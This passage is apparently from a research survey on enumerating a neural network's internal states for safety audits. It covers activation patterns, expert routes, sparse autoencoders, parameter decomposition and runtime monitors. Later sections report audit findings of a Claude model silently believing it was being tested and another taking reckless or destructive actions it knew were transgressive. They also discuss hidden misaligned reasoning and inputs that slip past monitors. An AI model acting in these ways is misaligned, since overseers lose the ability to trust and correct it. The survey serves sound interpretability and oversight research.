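For models with smooth units, Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations until these make up a chosen fraction of the layer's total, then count the rest as off and set them to zero. A model's critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which it keeps 99% of its accuracy. It tends to rise with model size but also varies by task. In LLaDA-8B, which writes text by filling in masked words over several passes, it ranged from 51% on one test to 83% on another. An auditor who used this rule would get different patterns depending on which task set the threshold. The rule also allows a 1% loss of accuracy, and a rare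 fault could depend on the small activations it discards.

Few studies have measured how often whole patterns repeat. Balestriero and colleagues write that each token will almost surely fall into a different region, but they base this on theory, not a count. Zhou and colleagues recorded much coarser patterns in a Llama 2 model, and even these differed for every query, which is consistent with that expectation. Szatkowski and colleagues compared the sets of active units between successive passes of LLaDA-8B and found too little overlap to reuse one pass's set in the next, except perhaps in the earliest layers.

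Balestriero and colleagues summarised the regions with seven numbers per layer, rather than recording which region each token falls in. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and variation, across the text's tokens, of the share of units that are on. The other three are the minimum, average and variation of the tokens' distances to the nearest region boundary. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models each yield 224 numbers for a text of any length.

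They used these numbers to detect toxic text. A linear classifier on the 224 numbers from Llama 2 had a 99.2% chance of ranking a random toxic text above a random harmless one, compared with 82.1% for the best of six ready-made toxicity classifiers. With only the first three layers, the chance was still about 95%, and the calculation took 5 milliseconds per text.

The comparison is biased towards the new method, because its classifier was trained on the same collection of texts that supplied the test. Many of the toxic examples were also made by inserting a toxic sentence at a random place in an ordinary document, while the harmless documents had no insertion, so a classifier could do well by detecting the break in the text. On a public collection of Wikipedia comments, where this objection does not apply, the method scored 99.9%, compared with 98.9% for the winner of an earlier contest.

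On/off patterns in a language model therefore contain information about what the text says, and a program can extract some of it with little computation. But the method discards the identity of the patterns, which Balestriero and colleagues call a very aggressive reduction, best suited to coarse distinctions. The method also needs labelled examples of what it looks for, whereas an auditor wants a list partly to find things nobody has thought to label.

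### Expert routing

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, a design described in *RouterInterp* (2026). In place of one feed-forward network, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for the current token. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. This choice is discrete by design and involves no approximation, because the other experts do not run at all. A token's route is the list of experts it uses in each layer.

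If the router's scores are affine functions of the token's vector, each choice of experts corresponds to a convex region of the layer's input space, with one inequality for every pair of a chosen and an unchosen expert. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, study a layer of $E$ ReLU experts with $w$ hidden units each and $d$ inputs. They prove that the maximum number of regions grows as

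$$\binom{E}{k}(kw)^{d}.$$

The first factor counts the possible choices of experts, and the second reflects how the chosen experts' units divide the space. A list of expert choices is therefore coarser than a list of activation patterns, because each choice covers many patterns. The analysis ignores the smooth weights that the layer uses to mix the experts' outputs.

Even the coarser list is very long. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives 93 layers, all but one of which have 896 experts and choose 16 for each token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, dates its release to July 2026 and adds that two further experts process every token. The number of possible choices in one layer is

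$$\binom{896}{16} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{33},$$

and over 92 layers it comes to about $10^{3115}$. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) lists 384 experts with 6 chosen, has about 4.3 trillion choices per layer.

Training also tends to spread tokens over many experts, because developers add a penalty for uneven use. Without it, a model often sends most tokens to a few experts. In the model that *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) examines, only 3 of 8,192 experts were never active. The choice of experts depends on context as well as on the token. For the word "bank", 86% of the experts differed between a text about rivers and a text about finance, so an auditor cannot list the routes by going through the vocabulary.

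### Which routes occur

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the routes tokens took through a model with 0.9 billion parameters and 24 layers of 16 experts. They counted only the top expert in each layer, which allows $16^{24}$, or about $10^{29}$, routes. They found 6,263,708 different routes across 7.18 million tokens.

The sample contains so many different routes that at least 74% of its 7.18 million tokens must have had a route that no other token shared. The Good-Turing estimate therefore gives the next token at least a 74% chance of taking a new route. This figure is rough because tokens from the same text are not independent, but the list of routes is still far from complete. Gu and colleagues describe the tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible routes, but the fraction had to be tiny because 7.18 million tokens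 can take at most 7.18 million routes.

They also estimate that the effective number of routes, meaning the number of equally common routes that would be just as unpredictable, is 4.8 million. The true value may be much higher, because this estimate can never exceed the number of tokens in the sample. After matching up the experts of neighbouring layers, they found that 62% of tokens stayed with the corresponding expert from one layer to the next, which keeps the effective number below about $10^{18}$. An auditor would need far more text to find where the true value lies between these limits.

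Gu and colleagues found common routes that mostly handle punctuation, people's names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained". An auditor could make sense of entries like these, but a rare fault is more likely to be among the millions of routes that appeared only once.

Developers can also shorten the list through the model's design. Gu and colleagues made groups of four neighbouring layers share one router, which cut the number of different routes to 5.1 million and slightly improved accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a model with shared routers for 1.25% of the usual time, then allowed only its most frequent routes for the rest of training.

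| Routes allowed | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% |
| 100 | 48.2% |
| 500 | 48.9% |
| no restriction | 48.7% |

The model with 500 routes did as well as the unrestricted one. Its list of routes is complete by construction, and a person could review all 500. The model is small and its accuracy is modest, so a large model might need many more routes.

### What an auditor can still list

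A complete list of activation patterns is infeasible for a large language model, except on a domain small enough to run input by input. Expert routes are more practical to record on such a domain. In Kimi K3, a token's route consists of $92 \times 16 = 1{,}472$ expert numbers, or less than two kilobytes, so all the routes for a million ten-token prompts would fit into about 18 gigabytes. The list of distinct routes would be much shorter than the list of inputs only if routes repeated far more often within one type of prompt than they did in Gu and colleagues' sample.

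In some layers, the choice of experts can be listed for every possible text. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that family of models, the first few layers choose experts by a fixed rule based only on the token's identity. An auditor could print the complete list, with one entry per vocabulary item, but it would reveal little about how the model works because the rule ignores context.

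Restricting the routes during training, as in the 500-route model, gives a complete list whose entries depend on context, but the list doesn't cover everything the model can do. Each token takes one of 500 routes, so a ten-token prompt allows up to $500^{10}$, or about $10^{27}$, combinations. Even within a single route, attention and the smooth units of the chosen experts can produce very different outputs. An auditor could use the list to show that the model never uses a particular combination of experts, but not that it never gives a particular answer.

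## Listing features or components instead of patterns

A network with 1,000 parts that can each be on or off has $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible combinations. Activation patterns and expert routes are combinations of this kind, so there are too many to list. A list of the parts themselves would have only 1,000 entries, which makes the 2022 proposal to enumerate a model's features attractive.

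The disadvantage is that checking parts one at a time doesn't show what they do together. In the six-unit network, for example, unit 4 on its own raises the answer, yet the answer is never positive when $y$ is zero or more, because unit 4 never adds more than $y$ and unit 5 subtracts exactly $y$. Seeing this requires checking the two units together. Among 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a fault could depend on an even larger group.

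### More features than dimensions

The units of a network are easy to list, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in a very small model that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the model stored more than two by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

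Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The model reads a feature by taking the dot product of its two numbers with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU correctly leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same step leaves only feature 2, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. Each of the two stored numbers also varies with at least four of the five features, so neither represents a single feature.

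### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second network that takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that stands for one candidate feature, and the matching number in $z$ gives its strength. Together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

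$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$, and the second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries for every input. The penalty makes an entry worth using only if it reduces the error enough. It also makes the strengths too small, so many newer versions instead keep only the $k$ largest strengths or learn a threshold for each entry. A person or a language model then labels each entry from the texts that activate it.

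Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of a typical size on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries for activation vectors of 2,304 numbers and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. A dictionary of this kind covers one place in the network, here the output of one of the 26 layers.

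### How much the dictionary leaves out

The simplest test of completeness is how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations. In one comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained dictionary accounted for 85% of the variance. The missing 15% affects what the model does, and it could be noise or contain a mechanism that no entry describes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) advise researchers who edit a feature to add the missing part back afterwards. Otherwise they cannot separate the effect of the edit from the effect of reconstruction error.

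One way to measure that damage is to replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a dictionary with 16 million entries replaced a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. The modified model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

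Replacing several layers is harder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so its features describe a computation instead of a stored vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders that span several layers, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The two models match exactly if researchers also correct the error at each layer and copy the attention weights from the original. But these corrections apply to one prompt at a time, so they don't add to the list of features.

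A small reconstruction error would not prove that the dictionary contains the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which they knew every feature. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 entries and the correct number active for each data point.

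When all the features were equally common, three of the four dictionaries explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four dictionaries then explained 71% of the variance, but the best found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary has the same weakness as a sample of activation patterns, because the rare entries that matter most to a safety audit are the most likely to be missing.

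The method that did best also depends on a setting, $k$, whose right value nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial test in which the method found 98.4% of 128 features with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores by training dictionaries that were partly random. In one version the directions stayed fixed at random values, in another they could move at most 37 degrees from a random start, and in a third the weights that decide when an entry activates were random.

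| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when an entry activates | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few entries identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely edits change one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that good scores are weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. It does not show that trained dictionaries are arbitrary, because the version that could move 37 degrees still had considerable room to learn. Even a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an edit can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

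### Lists that change from run to run

If a model has one true set of features, two training runs on the same data should produce the same dictionary of features. Barez and colleagues report that when the runs differ only in their random starting point, often fewer than half of the features match. Common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary a great deal.

The overlap between two runs gives a rough estimate of how much a dictionary misses, using the same calculation ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. If two runs find 10,000 features each and have 5,000 in common, the estimated total is $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 / 5{,}000 = 20{,}000$. This is probably too low, because both runs tend to find the same common features and miss the same rare ones. The estimate also assumes a fixed number of features to find.

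That assumption is doubtful, because larger dictionaries divide features more finely. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for "bank" splitting into "investment bank" and "river bank". Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries on a small language model, and nearly all the entries were used at both sizes. Their geometric checks indicated that the larger transcoders were mostly splitting old features rather than finding new ones. In the extreme, a dictionary could simply copy the data, with a separate entry for every data point.

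In a related failure, an entry stays off for inputs where it should be active. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words starting with S that stays off for "short" because a more specific entry for "short" already includes that information. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active entry than for two. An auditor who saw the general entry off would wrongly conclude that the property was absent.

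The pentagon shows that poor training is not the only cause of the problem. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. If the model's two numbers match that sum, features 1 and 3 could both be present at full strength, or feature 2 could be present alone at 0.62. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, and the sparsity penalty favours the second even if the first is true. The mathematical theory guarantees a unique answer only if the directions are close enough to perpendicular, which Barez and colleagues consider unlikely in large language models.

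### Does everything in a network have a feature?

Even with a perfect dictionary, an auditor could conclude that a model contains nothing dangerous only by assuming that anything dangerous would appear in it as a recognisable feature. There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, claiming that networks represent everything they compute with in this way and that each direction has a simple meaning a person can understand in isolation. Finding many such features does not show that nothing else exists.

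The most serious objection is that a system can behave as if it had a goal or knew a rule without representing it anywhere. A bacterium acts in ways that help it reproduce, but doesn't represent reproduction as a goal. A chess program may prefer one move to another because that move had a better average score across the many positions it searched. The program stores the preference, but the reasons for it are spread across the whole search. A language model might likewise mislead people consistently through many small habits, none of which involves a feature for deception, in which case a complete list of its features would look harmless.

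Other objections concern what the entries mean. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, which does not stand for anything in the program's input. If a network contains a similar variable, looking at the texts that activate it will not explain it. The same direction may also play different roles in different computations. It is also unclear which concepts are simple enough to have their own entry. "Dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds. A model that handles three colours and three shapes separately has six features, but a large dictionary might list nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

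The chess example may be extreme, since a language model probably does not run a long search while producing a single token, but a collection of habits can have the same effect without any search.

Researchers can also relax the definition of a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that let a feature occupy several dimensions or a curved surface, and others that describe a feature by its effect on the output as well as by the inputs that activate it. These methods would help with counters and with concepts that don't fit a single direction, but not with behaviour that has no representation.

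A third option is to change the model so that the dictionary fits. Barez and colleagues describe work that continues training a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder, so that the model's activations must be sparse combinations of the dictionary's entries. Another version trains the two together and keeps the entries perpendicular, which removes the ambiguity in the pentagon. The dictionary is then complete by construction for that part of the model. However, the audit applies only to the altered model, and the entries may still be hard to interpret.

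The most promising reply is to list the components the network computes with instead of the features it represents, because a habit with no feature of its own must still come from the network's weights.

### Dividing the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), worked on toy models and took a lot of computing resources because every component was as large as the whole network. Its successor the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, used much smaller components, and researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, calling their version adversarial parameter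 decomposition, or VPD.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Component $c$ measures how far the incoming activation points along $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along $u_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A separate matrix holds any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

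A second network estimates how important each component is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The estimates are correct if the model's output hardly changes when we replace $W$ with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

for every permitted choice of the numbers $m_c$. A component with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 can stay, go or shrink. Nobody can try every choice, so the training program draws some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. It also penalises importance, so that few components count as necessary for each token, and adds a further penalty for components that are necessary very often.

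The requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination rules out a trivial decomposition. Suppose the method created a separate component for every text in its training data, each of which made the model give the right output for that text. Removing all the other components would leave the output unchanged, so the decomposition would seem perfect, though it would be only a table of memorised answers. But removing only some of them would change the output, because the ones that remained would interfere, so this decomposition fails the requirement. The same argument explains why components should not split the way features do.

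This also held in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many components as in their main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Among methods for listing a model's parts, this is the clearest case in which the length of the list does not depend on how many components the researcher allows.

The main decomposition used 9,972 of its 38,912 available components, and an average of 205 were necessary for each token. Many had recognisable roles. In one layer, a component that responds to forms of the verb "to be" works together with one that responds to the word "it". Removing another component sharply reduced several heads' attention to recent tokens, which showed that the heads shared a single mechanism.

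The components do not fully reproduce the model, however. The table gives the average prediction error on new text (lower is better) and the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same error. All rows except the first omit the leftover matrix.

| Components kept | Prediction error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
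| Important ones, with the rest reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Deliberately searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components to remove did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the altered and original predictions, with zero meaning identical. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of components that the method marks as irrelevant for a token can therefore change the output completely.

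Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance may be too much to ask, because a search can combine many tiny effects that never matter in normal use. They suggest requiring only enough resistance to cover the removals that researchers would realistically make. This is sensible for someone studying or editing a model, but an auditor who wants to rule out a rare hidden mechanism is looking for, among other things, small effects that add up in unusual circumstances.

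Parameter decomposition also makes it possible to list some interactions. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of one query-matrix component and one key-matrix component. In the model's second layer, the query matrix has 15 components in use and the key matrix has 48, so 720 pairs account for the scores in every head, apart from the leftover weights. Feed-forward units can combine many components at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of how they do so. Their diagrams show how strongly components influence one another on a given text, but a diagram alone is not enough to calculate the model's output. There are about $10^{432}$ ways to choose 205 components out of 9,972, so an auditor would need general rules for how components combine.

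### Training with mostly zero weights

Interactions would be easier to trace if each part were connected to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code under this restriction. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

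They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced the full model's performance on the task, which shows that the model was relying on that circuit.

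The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its main parts have to the rest of the network. The other 32 may serve other purposes, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

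By studying another circuit, Gao and colleagues found a fault they had not been looking for. To decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes made the complete model give wrong answers, and the first also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An audit by listing is supposed to produce results like this, where the description of a mechanism leads directly to inputs on which it fails.

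In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tried to interpret single weights without starting from a task. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. A list of all the nonzero weights is complete by definition, so a method that explained every one of them would have no missing entries.

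The main obstacle is the amount of computation and labor required. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took a researcher about a day, although they had chosen the simplest-looking ones. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way, or to explain an existing one fully. Instead, they suggest training a sparse model to imitate a large one on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception. In early tests with small models, they changed the "quotation mark" signal in a sparse model and translated the change into an ordinary model, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark.

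### What audits of frontier models use

Anthropic has used interpretability in several audits of its own models before release, but mostly to investigate particular behaviours. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

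Describing activations in sentences avoids having to choose a dictionary, since a sentence can describe a combination of properties that nobody has listed. But the training does not directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Each description also covers only one activation, so it can show that a model suspected it was being tested on a given occasion, but not that the model never suspects this.

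Later audits used internal evidence in a similar way. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such findings require only that the model represents the relevant property in the case being examined, so they do not depend on the strong feature hypothesis.

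Time is another limit. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced 24 hours of alignment testing before its staff could use the model in tools that act on their behalf. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen assessments at once. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but the most worrying behaviour was discovered only later.

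Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the aim of a full inventory. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team long focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. During 2026 it shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without showing their reasoning, so reading what they write is less useful.

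The conclusions of the 2026 audits are judgements about risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had increased the company's uncertainty. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

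Both refer to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which gives the full argument. Drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an assessment of the current models' alignment, it concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. None of these conclusions depends on a complete list of features or mechanisms.

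## Watching for unlisted patterns at run time

An auditor who cannot list every activation pattern can store the ones that occurred in training and use a program called a monitor to warn when a different one appears in use. The monitor runs alongside the network on every input. After a warning, the rest of the system can discard the network's answer, call a person or, in a car, slow down.

Recording the state of every unit would make a monitor useless in all but very small networks. Sattelberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of MNIST images shared a region with another image, so nearly every new image would set off a warning. Practical monitors therefore store the on/off states of units in only one or a few layers, so that one stored pattern can cover many regions.

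### Building a monitor

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) designed a monitor for image classifiers, with self-driving cars in mind. They choose a layer close to the output, where units tend to respond to high-level features of a picture. After training, they run the network on its training images again and store, for each class, the patterns of the images in that class that the network classified correctly. They then add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $g$ units (a Hamming distance of at most $g$).

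```
build(layer, g):
    for each class c:
        zone[c] ← patterns, at this layer, of the training inputs of
                  class c that the network classifies correctly
        repeat g times:
            add to zone[c] every pattern that differs in one unit
            from a pattern already in zone[c]

check(input):
    c ← the class the network predicts
    warn if the input's pattern at this layer is not in zone[c]
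```

The check depends on the predicted class. If the network classifies a scooter as a car, the monitor checks whether the scooter's pattern is among those for cars.

The sets can become large, so Cheng and colleagues store each one as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a chart of yes-or-no questions about the units that ends in either "listed" or "not listed". Suppose a monitor for the six-unit network stores the two patterns 110110 and 110010. The first question is whether unit 1 is on. A "no" leads straight to "not listed", while a "yes" leads to the same question about unit 2, and so on. The chart skips unit 4, because both of its states are on the list. Branches that continue in the same way share a single copy of that continuation, which saves more space. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored unit, however many patterns the chart contains.

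BDDs also make it easy to enlarge the set. If the only stored pattern is 001, deleting the question about the first unit gives a chart that accepts 001 and 101. Deleting the second question instead adds 011, and deleting the third adds 000. Together, the three charts accept every pattern within a distance of 1 of 001. The program doesn't have to list the new patterns one by one, which matters because a pattern of 40 units has 820 others within a distance of 2.

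The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of its questions. Finding the best order is NP-complete in general, according to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023). Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 units. For a wider layer, they monitor only the units whose output most affects the score of the class in question, and let the others take any state. In the last layer before the output, this effect is the weight that connects the unit to the class.

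The remaining choice is $g$. The monitor warns about ordinary inputs if $g$ is too small and accepts everything if it is too large. Cheng and colleagues raise $g$ step by step on labelled validation images that were not used in training, until the network is reasonably likely to be wrong when the monitor warns. They give no numerical rule for when to stop.

### How many errors it catches

Their MNIST network has 40 units in its last hidden layer and misclassifies 1.19% of the validation images. With $g = 0$, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. With $g = 2$, the monitor flagged 0.6%, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of those. Cheng and colleagues do not report what share of the network's errors the monitor caught, but it can be calculated from these figures. The table gives the counts per 10,000 images, of which the network misclassifies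 119.

| $g$ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Correct answers flagged | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

An unlisted pattern is a sign that the network may be wrong. At $g = 0$, the network was wrong on flagged images nine times as often as on images in general, and at $g = 2$, about 27 times as often. But the larger setting makes each warning more credible mainly by missing most of the errors, with 100 of the 119 passing without a warning. The smaller setting catches most of them but raises eight false alarms for every error it finds. The published figures may also be slightly optimistic, since they come from the validation images used to choose $g$.

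A second experiment used German traffic signs and monitored 21 units for one class, the stop sign. As $g$ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images flagged fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of flagged images that were misclassified rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages fit a set of 240 images in which the number flagged fell from 79 to 11, while the number of errors among them fell only from 8 to 6. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, but it is based on only a few errors. The total number of errors among these images is unknown because the published error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign.

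With $g = 0$, the Good-Turing estimate roughly predicts the alarm rate in deployment, as long as the inputs there resemble those in training.

### Ranges of values

An on/off record leaves out how strongly a unit responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead store the lowest and highest values that each unit took in training. For a layer of $d$ units, these ranges form a $d$-dimensional box, and the monitor warns if any unit leaves its range.

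Their worked example uses a layer of two units. For training inputs of the first class, the first unit ranges from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second from 0.45 to 0.51. For the second class, the ranges are 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. One training input of the second class gave the values (0.02, 0.33), so both units were on, as they are for every training input of the first class. If the network wrongly assigned an input with these values to the first class, an on/off monitor would not warn, but a range monitor would, because both values fall outside that class's ranges.

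Ranges have the opposite weakness, because they ignore which units are on together. Suppose every training input turned on one or the other of two units, but never both. Each unit's range then runs from zero to some positive value, so an input that turns both on may fall inside the box. An on/off monitor would catch it. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the training inputs of each class into clusters and building a separate box around each cluster.

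A box needs only two numbers per unit, and a lookup only compares each unit's value with them, so the 200-unit limit no longer applies. Boxes also work for smooth units, which have no exact off state. Henzinger and colleagues tried some more complicated shapes, which would fit the training values more closely, but found the results unconvincing. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after a preliminary study of the alternatives, partly because they are efficient to build, store and search.

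### Monitors that tolerate small changes

Both kinds of monitor can react to trivial differences. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that small changes in daylight could set off false alarms for a car on a laboratory race track.

Cheng's solution is to also record how the monitored units could behave near each training input. For each training input, a program lets every value change by up to $\Delta$ and uses interval arithmetic to bound each monitored unit's value. A range monitor widens its ranges to include these bounds. An on/off monitor stores "on" if a unit is certain to stay on, "off" if it is certain to stay off, and accepts both states otherwise.

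In the six-unit network, the training input $x = 2$, $y = 2.5$ has the pattern 110110. With $\Delta = 0.5$, the input to unit 4 can be anywhere between $-0.5$ and $1.5$, so the unit could be on or off, while the other five units cannot switch. The monitor therefore stores both 110110 and 110010, and a reading of $x = 2.4$, $y = 2.3$ no longer causes a warning. The same method can allow for changes at an intermediate layer instead of the input. It also works for monitors that use two bits per unit to record which of four intervals the unit's value falls in.

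This cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images on the race track, where a network planned the car's path from camera images. At 10 images a second, that is a drop from about 220 false alarms an hour to about 45. Cheng says that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but gives no figures.

The monitor is guaranteed not to warn about any input within $\Delta$ of a training input, whether or not the network's answer is correct. If an attacker changes a training image by less than $\Delta$ so that the network gives a wrong answer, the monitor will still accept the image.

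### What "sound" means

Researchers in this field call their pattern monitors sound, but they mean something much narrower than the soundness of a verifier, whose proofs of safety are always correct. A warning from the monitor of Cheng and colleagues guarantees only that no correctly classified training input of the predicted class had a pattern within a distance $g$ of the new input's pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee should make such a monitor easier to certify than one based on statistics.

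The guarantee does not cover whether the network's answer is right or wrong. On MNIST with $g = 2$, the answer was correct in about two thirds of the cases that caused a warning. The absence of a warning does not mean that the answer is right either. A monitor that accepted every possible pattern would also be sound, because it would never issue any warnings, false or otherwise. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms on the race track hardly ever issued a warning.

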